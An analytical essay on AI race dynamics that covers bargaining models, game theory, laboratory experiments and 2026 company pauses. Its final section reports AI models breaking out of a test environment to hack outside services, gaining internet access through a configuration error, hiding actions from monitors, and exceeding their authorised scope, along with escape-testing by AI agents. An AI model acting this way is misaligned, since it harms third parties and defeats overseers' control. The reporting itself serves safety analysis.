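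Parties may also see a rival's share as a harm. Carl Shulman says that Elon Musk helped found and fund OpenAI in significant part because he feared what Google's leaders would do with powerful AI. Suppose the weaker side thinks the leader would do as much harm with any resource as the weaker side would do good with it. The weaker side's demand then rises from 15% to 28%. If the leader feels the same way about its rival, its demand rises from 59% to 72%, and the two demands add up to exactly 100% (own arithmetic). Both sides would then value an even split no more than extinction, so they have nothing to gain jointly from safety.

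| Situation | Leader demands | Rival demands | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept the risk | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| Only the rival denies the risk | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| Only the leader denies the risk | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Only the rival sees the other's share as harm | 59% | 28% | 13% |
| Both see the other's share as harm | 72% | 28% | 0% |

*Smallest acceptable shares with linear values, chances of winning of 80% and 20%, and a cut in risk from 30% to 5% (own arithmetic).*

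Probably few governments are that hostile. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that states would likely prefer "to be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs". If each side thinks the other would use resources a fifth as well as it would, the demands fall to 52% and 8% (own arithmetic). The paper also warns that expecting to survive a defeat can make states more tempted to break an agreement, because losing the race is then less frightening. This is a problem once the terms of the agreement are fixed.

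The shares that the parties demand fall much further if catastrophe is far worse than losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence to exceed the whole benefit of winning safely. Even if the harm only equals that benefit, the leader in the first example would accept 33%, and its rival would do better with no share at all than by racing (own arithmetic). But this assumes that the agreement lowers the risk for both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that in a race where the winner takes nearly everything, the size of the catastrophe deters nobody, because a party that holds back alone still faces it.

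### Why rivals miss deals they would both prefer

Wars raise the same puzzle, since a settlement would usually leave both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) discusses three possible reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one: private information, an inability to commit to a deal, and goods that nobody can divide. Fearon's answer is the basis of the model that Goldstein applied to AI systems.

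Fearon assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their country's survival, and suggests Hitler as a possible exception. If a party cares mainly about having everything, so that half the future is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole, there may be no division that every party prefers to racing, even without any misunderstanding. Two such parties with 80% and 20% chances of winning the race would demand 77% and 38% of the future, or 115% in total, even if both knew that an agreement would cut the risk from 30% to 5% (own arithmetic). A movement that wants the whole world to live by its rules might think this way.

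#### Private information

Rivals know more about their own strength and intentions than others do, and they often gain by hiding or exaggerating them. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but it couldn't simply tell the Russians how strong it was, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

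AI developers face a similar difficulty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, points out that satellites can help a government estimate the size of a rival's data centres but can't easily show which algorithms run inside them. A rival's capabilities are even harder to judge when companies keep their best systems for internal use. A developer could prove its lead by showing a rival how its system works, but the rival might then catch up.

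Parties can also hide how much they fear catastrophe. In the first example, a rival that took the risk seriously would accept 15%, while one that denied it would hold out for 20%, so a frightened government has a reason to sound unconcerned. The leader could offer 20% and be sure of a deal, or offer 15% and risk a refusal. With linear values, it does better on average by offering 15% if it is more than 80% sure that the rival is frightened. It would then accept up to a one-in-five chance of a race that carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, in order to keep an extra 5% of the future (own arithmetic).

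Asking the rival how much it fears AI doesn't help, because a frightened rival would claim to be unafraid, just as a fearless one would. In July 1914, German leaders heard repeated warnings that Russia would fight, and largely dismissed them as bluster. Fearon argues that states may have to do something costly or dangerous, such as mobilising troops, to be believed. A government that wants to seem unafraid of AI might similarly have to continue a training run that it privately considers reckless.

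*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that such failures come from the parties' incentives, so more capable AI wouldn't remove them by default.

Private information probably can't explain all the disagreement about AI, though. Fearon's strict version of the theory assumes that rational people with the same information reach the same conclusions. AI researchers have read many of the same papers, yet their estimates of the risk range from near zero to near certainty. Fearon allows that leaders may find a complicated world hard to judge, and suspects that this explains more misjudgements of military strength than secrets do. If the same is true of AI, governments could open their laboratories to each other and still disagree about p.

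#### Inability to commit

Even if the parties agree about everything, one of them may expect the other to break the deal later. Before the First World War, Russia might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary that it would show restraint in the Balkans. But Russia was growing stronger, and once it was strong enough to ignore the promise, nobody could have enforced it. A declining power may fight because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime. Fearon stresses that Russia needn't have had any hidden plan of conquest for Austria-Hungary to have this fear.

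Superintelligence could shift power faster than any army has. The LessWrong post estimates a more than 50% chance that a country that develops it alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries might be happy for a rival to get there first if it could guarantee to share the benefits, but nobody could later force it to hand over the wealth it had promised.

Suppose the leader promises its rival a share of the future, but the rival thinks the leader may not keep the promise. The leader in the first example would rather race than give up more than 41% of the future. A rival with linear values would accept a 41% share only if it saw at least a 36% chance of receiving it. A rival that valued a share s at s^0.1 would need only a 16% chance (own arithmetic).

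*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) looks at how the United States could reassure other countries that it wouldn't use advanced AI to destroy them. A government can usually make a promise more believable by staking something valuable on it, such as its reputation or a large sum of money. But a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied, and a damaged reputation matters less to a country that no longer needs allies. The country's leaders may also be replaced, or the prospect of dominance may change what they want.

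Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, because a rival will have several doubts at once. It may not be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy anyone. If the rival gave each of these a 50% chance, given the ones before it, it would put its chance of being destroyed at 12.5% (own arithmetic). A modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war, but it would do less to persuade the rival to give up its own AI programme in return for a promised share.

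A large advantage from cheating also makes deals fragile. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A secret AI project during a pause could give one side a similar opportunity. In the first example, if cheating would raise either side's chance of winning by more than about 18 percentage points, no division would keep both sides honest (own arithmetic, assuming that cheating brings back the full 30% risk).

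Forethought discusses several ways to enforce a division without a world government. The two sides could grow in step, so that each could always punish the other before falling too far behind. They could install AI systems that carry out the terms even against the wishes of the country that built them, or create a joint military force controlled by such systems. All of these depend on inspection, because each country would have to be sure that its rival's system did what the rival claimed and that nobody was building a more powerful one elsewhere.

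What the parties divide can itself be a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted in order to defend Leningrad, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more. Giving a rival advanced computer chips has the same drawback. If the leader's chips raised the rival's chance of winning from 20% to 40%, the smallest share the rival would accept would rise from 15% to 29% (own arithmetic).

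But handing over some power can keep the peace. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours make matching gains, to give them less reason to attack. If a leader shared enough chips that it could no longer pull ahead, its rival might not need to rely on the leader's promises. This would suit a leader that fears war more than it wants to win.

Agreements with AI systems might lack another support that agreements between human rivals have. Goldstein points out that enemies often limit a war by respecting things they both have, such as borders, cities and civilians. An AI system may have none of these, so the two sides would have no obvious limits to agree on.

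#### Goods that nobody can divide

Rivals may be unable to split the thing they want. Two princes can't both sit on the Spanish throne, and a dispute over who should take it set off the Franco-Prussian War. Control of a single superintelligent system might seem indivisible too, since the system can't fully obey two governments that give it opposite orders.

Fearon finds this the least convincing of the three reasons, because rivals can usually pay each other or link one dispute to another. The two governments could divide what the system produces, or give each other a veto over certain of its uses. They could also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts without going to war.

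A lottery for control of AI would work well on paper. Suppose the leader got a 72% chance of complete control and its rival a 28% chance, and the orderly process cut the risk from 30% to 5%. The leader's chance of ending up with everything would rise from 56% to 68%, and its rival's from 14% to 27% (own arithmetic). Both should prefer this to racing, whether their values are linear or satiable. But after the draw, the loser would have a strong incentive to start racing again. The obstacle is that the parties can't commit to accepting the result, and they would face the same problem even if they could divide the prize.

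### Which payment costs each party least?

So far the parties have traded shares of the future, but they could also trade time or money, and people differ greatly in how much they lose by giving up each. Someone with satiable values who cares about people now alive would lose almost nothing by giving up a tenth of the distant galaxies. They would lose about 7% of what they care about in a ten-year delay, because about 7% of people would die during it.

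Someone with linear, impersonal values would lose 10% by giving up the same galaxies. They would lose only about 0.1% by waiting ten years, if other threats carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe per decade (own arithmetic).

| Party | Gives up most cheaply | Resists giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable values, cares about people now alive | Distant resources | Years of delay |
| Linear, impersonal values | Years of delay | Distant resources |
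| Sees a rival's share as harm | Time, if the rival waits too | Anything the rival can use |
| Forethought's cautious AI | Nearly all control of the future | The first few hundred dollars |

Giving up some money matters fairly little under both human attitudes in the first two rows. Losing one per cent of income for ten years would hurt Americans now alive far less than a ten-year delay, and it would hardly affect the distant future. Money is therefore useful for settling small differences, though it can't replace a long delay if safety research simply takes time.

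How much a party loses by delaying also depends on who else has to wait. Shulman thinks that most leaders of AI companies who expect to build superintelligence would want to take a year or two for safety testing if they had no competitors. They mainly fear falling behind, so they would lose much less from a pause that binds everyone than from one they took alone.

Differences like these make moral trade possible, but the trades don't always make people safer. Suppose two groups each own half of the distant galaxies, and a ten-year delay would cut the risk from 20% to 15%. The group that cares about people now alive slightly prefers to launch at once, because the delay would on average cause more deaths among them than it would prevent. The group with linear, impersonal values strongly prefers to wait. If the law already requires the delay, the first group can offer the second some of its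 galaxies in return for supporting an early launch. The second group should accept once its share rises from 50% to a little over 53% (own arithmetic). Both groups would prefer this trade to the delay, but it would leave everyone facing a 20% risk instead of 15%.

If there is no such law, the group that wants to wait can't persuade the other group by offering it more galaxies, because the other group has little use for them. The offer has to be something that living people want, and medical research would be a good choice. If the research lowered the share of people who die during the ten years from 7% to below 5.9%, the group that cares about people now alive would also prefer to wait (own arithmetic).

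## Why might rivals race even when all would gain from restraint?

Two rivals can both prefer restraint to a race and still end up racing. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this common view with four payoffs before rejecting it. If both sides hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Each side therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Salib and Goldstein described the same prisoner's dilemma between people and AI systems.

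Those numbers rest on the assumption that a rival does best when it alone races. Several researchers have instead worked out the payoffs from more basic facts, such as how many developers there are, how much they dislike each other and how dangerous it is to hurry. They disagree about when restraint is possible, mostly because they make different assumptions about what rivals can see and whether they can respond.

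### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level z between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus z, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability z and otherwise causes a disaster.

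How far the teams cut safety depends on their enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0, it is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, so it has no reason to take risks. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ points, and each win it takes from a rival is worth z × e to it. But it also adds a point of risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when:

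z = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams lowers z because a team in a crowded race probably won't win, so it worries less about making its own AI dangerous. The advantage of being faster stays the same.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
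| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

*Risk of disaster when µ = 2, so that dropping all safety makes up for half the range of skill (own arithmetic from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas).*

These races become more dangerous when teams know more about their own skill or each other's. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to have a chance of winning. If everyone's skill is public, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. A leader with a close rival therefore takes large risks.

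There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, making every team's skill public can be safer than having each team know only its own. Adding teams can also make a race safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five (own arithmetic), because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

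### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms make a race riskier. In their model, firms divide resources between speed and safety, and they put more into speed when the industry is split among more firms. Once the market passes a certain size, firms keep racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good.

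A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, as Dziuda explains in a quote published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work. Suppose five equal firms are racing, success is worth 1 to the winner, and there is a 30% chance that the race instead ends in a catastrophe that costs every firm 4. Even a firm that was sure to win the race would lose 0.5 on average. But a firm that drops out expects to lose 1.2 because the others are still racing, while a firm that stays in expects to lose only 1.06 because it has a one-in-five chance of winning. Every firm therefore stays in, although all of them would be better off if nobody raced. This arithmetic is our own and assumes that one firm's exit doesn't change the risk.

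This may explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want regulation that binds everyone. In the model, a firm can also help itself by committing to go slowly, but only if its rivals believe the commitment and slow down in response.

The effect of restricting computing power depends on how many firms are competing. Giving every firm more of it always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also lower the risk, because they spend part of it on safety. A tax on AI chips, which Jones suggested as a way to pay for research, could therefore raise the risk when there are few firms.

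### When rivals can respond to each other

Developers in these models choose their level of safety once, but real companies can watch their rivals and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), prompted by that September's calls for slower development, models two firms that can do so. Both care only about profit and choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed).

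The level of AI capability that society can safely handle, called the safety threshold, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face the same risk of a disaster that ends all their profits, and this risk generally grows as the firm gets further above the threshold.

A firm moving at full speed raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate d.

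Suppose both firms start at the threshold. If they pace themselves, meaning that they move at speed g and stay on it, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no risk. For each dollar of current yearly profit, pacing forever is worth:

1 / (d − g(α − β))

If both race at full speed, their profits grow at α − β until a disaster ends them. Let λ be the *effective hazard*, the constant yearly rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. Racing forever is then worth:

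1 / (d − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing pays at least as well as racing if the bottom of its fraction is no larger, which requires:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the firms' extra profit growth from racing. Joint pacing is therefore worthwhile for the firms if the yearly rate of disaster is at least as high as that extra growth.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, d = 3, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. If one unit of time is ten years, a firm at full speed adds 20% a year to its own profits and takes 10% a year from its rival's, and the effective hazard is 9% a year. Pacing is better because racing adds only five percentage points of growth a year, which is less than the hazard. Pacing is worth 4 years of current profit to each firm, and racing is worth about 3.4 (own arithmetic).

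The firms might still race. If a firm's rival will race no matter what, slowing down doesn't protect the firm from the rival's gains, and it gives up all the growth from its own faster development, (1 − g)α, or 10% a year in the example. Racing is then the better choice unless the effective hazard is above 10%. Slowing down also reduces the risk only until the rival overtakes the firm.

| Effective hazard in the example | Which patterns can last |
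|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Only pacing |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. At 9%, a firm with a small lead does slightly worse if it waits for a determined racer to catch up and then resumes racing than if it races all along. But if each firm expects the other to pace, and to race forever if anyone breaks away, both are better off pacing. *Against racing to AGI* makes the same point about its own table, arguing that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but that a country can influence whether its opponent does.

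### How much danger would profit-seeking firms accept?

The firms in this model would race even at an effective hazard of 4% a year, which gives about a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years (own arithmetic, assuming a constant hazard). They count only their own lost profits, so a firm that also cared about everybody else's lives would slow down at a much lower risk.

Safety research can help or harm, depending on what it changes. If it makes the threshold rise at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, both limits in the table halve, to 2.5% and 5%, and restraint becomes easier. But if it only makes going above the threshold less dangerous, cutting the hazard from 9% to 4%, firms that were pacing safely would start to race (own arithmetic). And when the risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, two firms can remain stuck in a race even if safety advances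 almost as fast as they do.

Pacing also has to start before safety falls far behind. AI that is already above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause, so a late pause means years of risk and lost growth, and the leader prefers to keep racing. If the leader slows down, the other firm races until it catches up, so the leader has to give up its lead.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even firms that cooperate may not choose safety, because under some conditions both earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the threshold than by staying on it. The firms can also trade only their speed, so the model leaves out deals in which a laggard offers the leader a larger share of the future in return for slowing down.

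### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

A firm that uses its best systems only internally can race in secret while its rival keeps to the agreed pace. By the time the rival finds out and responds, the firm has a lasting lead.

Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle range, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough. With a constant hazard of 9% and the other numbers from the example, restraint can survive a delay of up to about six years. At 6%, where the firms have less to gain from restraint, the limit is between ten and eleven months. If profits, risk and safety all moved ten times as fast, the limits would be about seven months and one month (own arithmetic). Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

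This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. But the teams in their model can't respond to each other, so a team learns only whether a rival is close enough to be worth taking risks to beat. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also see whether a rival is speeding up, and an agreement needs that kind of information so that firms can punish a rival that does.

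Openness may be less dangerous than it looks, even without an agreement. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object to the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its lead, because real research involves luck. When they add luck to a model of a race between two developers, revealing both developers' abilities leads them to cut safety if they are close together and to compete less if they are far apart. Revealing abilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when tiny leads nearly always decide the race. When luck matters more, revealing them is often safer.

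Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous the more the risk depends on the loser, because developers who are behind cut more corners and each relies on the others to be careful.

Emery and colleagues use the Manhattan Project as an example of how ignorance of a rival's progress can encourage risk-taking. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the American government to wait for more calculations. The team showed this was improbable, but some members stayed worried until after the first test. Emery and colleagues say the government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got.

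### When would a government choose to pause?

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state either pauses, which is safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how sure both are that anyone can build superintelligence, and how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

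They find four possible situations. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If they fear it too little, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, both may prefer to pause, but only if each trusts the other to do the same. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the laggard takes the chance to race.

A simplified case shows how much states must fear catastrophe before they prefer to pause. Suppose the states are equally strong, the winner takes everything, and a state that races alone is sure to win. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory. Racing alone gives an 85% chance of victory and a 15% chance of catastrophe, so pausing is better only if a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. Even then, a state that expects its rival to race should race too (own arithmetic).

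In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back even if they think disaster is no worse than losing all their profits, because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states choose only once, so only fear of catastrophe can restrain them. That assumption seems too pessimistic, because governments can inspect each other and restart their programmes.

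Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because public statements, government actions and polls since 2023 show growing concern about AI. But much of this evidence concerns researchers and voters, who may not influence the few people who decide. It also doesn't separate how bad people think a catastrophe would be from how likely they think it is. A president who agrees that extinction would be the worst possible outcome may still race because he thinks it won't happen.

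### What people do in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and analysed the choices of 338 people. Each participant played a company that chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps and earned more money immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

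The company that was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, but it could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was proportional to how often it had chosen unsafe development. For a winner that had always chosen it, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

In a race of average length, two players who always chose safe development would get 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development would each get about 61 on average in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version (own arithmetic). Pairs therefore had a lot to gain from restraint in the two riskier versions, but participants often chose unsafe development in all three.

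Neither of the researchers' main preregistered predictions held up. People took risks about equally often in the 60% and 90% versions, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The clearest pattern the researchers found afterwards was that people responded to their opponent. If two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one (own arithmetic from the published estimates).

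The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (own arithmetic). This result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis included the player's first-round choice. If the player had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent a safe one, the estimated odds fell slightly with each step behind. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people take more risks when they fall behind, though they may well do so.

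It also leaves out the shared risk of an AI catastrophe. A setback hurt only the player who had won, and the loser kept everything earned along the way, so neither had to worry that the other's recklessness would ruin them both.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and versions of it with three to five companies. Adding companies had no consistent effect, and models that took risks equally often could respond quite differently to their opponents. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the race, so their choices are weak evidence of how people or future AI systems would behave.

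### When everyone shares the loss

Experiments that simulate climate change resemble a shared catastrophe more closely. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. Each group had to pay a total of €120 into a common fund over ten rounds. If a group fell short, everyone in it risked losing whatever they had left. Half of the groups reached the target when that risk was 90%, one in ten did when it was 50%, and none did when it was 10%.

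The failures at 10% risk were sensible, since paying a fair share left each person with €20, while paying nothing left them with €36 on average. At 50%, the two options were equal on average. At 90%, paying left each person with €20 and refusing left them with €4 on average (own arithmetic), yet half of the groups still failed. People may fail to show restraint even when it would clearly leave them better off and everyone knows the risk.

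Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, varied what the groups knew. Most groups avoided the loss when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute, but they almost always failed when the required amount could lie anywhere in a wide range. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

This is bad news for pacing AI, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. Nobody today knows how capable an AI system can be before it becomes too dangerous, so each developer can persuade itself that the next step is still safe. Agreeing on a specific limit, even a somewhat arbitrary one, might therefore do more for restraint than convincing everyone that a catastrophe would be terrible.

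Role-playing exercises are less controlled but include more of the politics. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game in which people play governments and AI companies. Companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Players often deceived each other and found it hard to trust agreements to slow down. When a race split the world into two blocs, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between rivals.

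These are the facilitators' recollections, and the game puts players in something like a race, so the sessions can't show how likely a race is. In a shift that bears on what rivals might concede, the facilitators themselves became more willing over time to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement guaranteed that Western states could keep governing themselves.

### When rivals disagree about the danger

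In all these models, rivals agree about how dangerous it is to hurry. AI researchers don't, and company leaders and governments probably don't either.

Suppose one of Fudenberg and Koh's firms puts the effective hazard at 9% a year and the other puts it at 3%. The sceptical firm thinks racing is worth 4.3 years of profit and pacing only 4, so it races. The worried firm would pace if its rival did, but against a rival that races regardless, it would slow down only if it put the hazard above 10%. Both firms therefore race, even though their average estimate of 6% would be high enough for pacing if both believed it (own arithmetic, with a constant hazard).

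A firm may also race because of what it believes about its rival. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms deciding when to stop developing a dangerous technology, where each thinks the other might be irrational and never stop. If trust is too low, rational firms always race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A firm confident that AI is safe could look just like one that will never stop, so a single such firm might be enough to keep worried rivals racing.

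Unlike the firms in these models, real companies could pay each other to slow down. By its own estimate, the sceptical firm would lose about 0.35 years of profit by pacing, while the worried firm would gain about 0.55. The worried firm could cover the sceptic's loss and still gain (own arithmetic). It would have to pay in instalments, so that the sceptic couldn't take the money and race. It would also need to know that the sceptic wasn't bluffing.

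## What have AI companies and governments agreed to give up?

AI companies slowed down several times in 2026, usually for a few weeks and in response to misbehavior by their own systems. These pauses weren't part of a bargain with a rival, but they are still some evidence of what companies will give up for safety, because stopping work is a sacrifice even for a company that does it to protect itself.

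### Weeks of lost training

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then found early signs that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

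OpenAI says that the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the burden continues after the pause. Monitoring models for dangerous behaviour takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. If a company monitored all its work this way, it would get about 17% less done with the same chips. For a company whose computing power doubles every year, that is a setback of about three months (own arithmetic). OpenAI's setback is presumably smaller, because it doesn't monitor everything.

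In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days, resuming both on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They found several ways out, which OpenAI says it has closed.

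Outsiders can't easily tell how much the pauses improved safety. Earlier in the year, METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

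The two pauses totalled 25 days. Even if they had delayed the whole field by that long, cutting the risk of AI catastrophe by about 0.07 percentage points would have justified them at Barnett's rate of one point per year of delay, and about 0.007 points would have been enough at Greenblatt's overall rate (own arithmetic). Almost anyone who takes the danger seriously would accept that trade. OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to stop, since it has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pauses therefore set only a low minimum for what OpenAI will give up.

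Anthropic also lost some time. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Holding back a finished product means losing sales as well as time, though customers may not want a model that exceeds its instructions. If the company still uses the shelved model in its own research, it may lose revenue without slowing down very much.

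### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but removed the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The change is defensible, since a company that pauses alone in a close race achieves little and loses its influence over what happens next. But the new condition is hard to meet in the close races where people might most want a pause. Suppose three companies adopt it and are all within a few weeks of each other. None has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all three believe their safeguards are inadequate.

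The change also shows that a company gives up little by making a promise it can later rewrite. OpenAI is rewriting its own main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says it wants the rules to cover training as well as release, which would broaden them, but it could narrow them again just as easily.

### "An extra year or two"

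On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the whole industry to slow down. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* summarises his argument. In 2023 he didn't think slowing down made much sense, because models couldn't yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He says they now can, and that researchers can learn a lot from studying how they fail. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk, if companies spend the time on safety. He warns that within six to twelve months, AI without enough safeguards could direct swarms of agents capable of taking over large parts of the internet.

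A two-year delay is easy to justify on most of the views considered so far. About 1.5% of people now alive would die in that time at the current death rate. Even someone who cares only about people now alive, and expects superintelligence to give survivors extremely long lives, should accept the delay if it lowers a 20% risk to below about 18.8% (own arithmetic).

Other company leaders responded within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace over nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" and recirculated his own proposal that competitors review each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward". He had already proposed an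 industry standards body that would test the most advanced models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less persuaded. He suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If he means it, he would be a difficult partner for the others, because a company that trusts its own judgement about when to stop sees little benefit in a pause that binds everyone. Its rivals also can't easily tell whether it will stop when they would.

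The endorsements didn't commit anyone to a particular length of delay. The firmest promise was to give independent evaluators the same kind of access to a company that its employees have. Amodei proposed this, and Altman said OpenAI would do it too. A company that does this gives up some secrecy and risks evaluators finding something embarrassing. Based on the models of pacing, better information about what rivals are doing could make a later slowdown easier to sustain.

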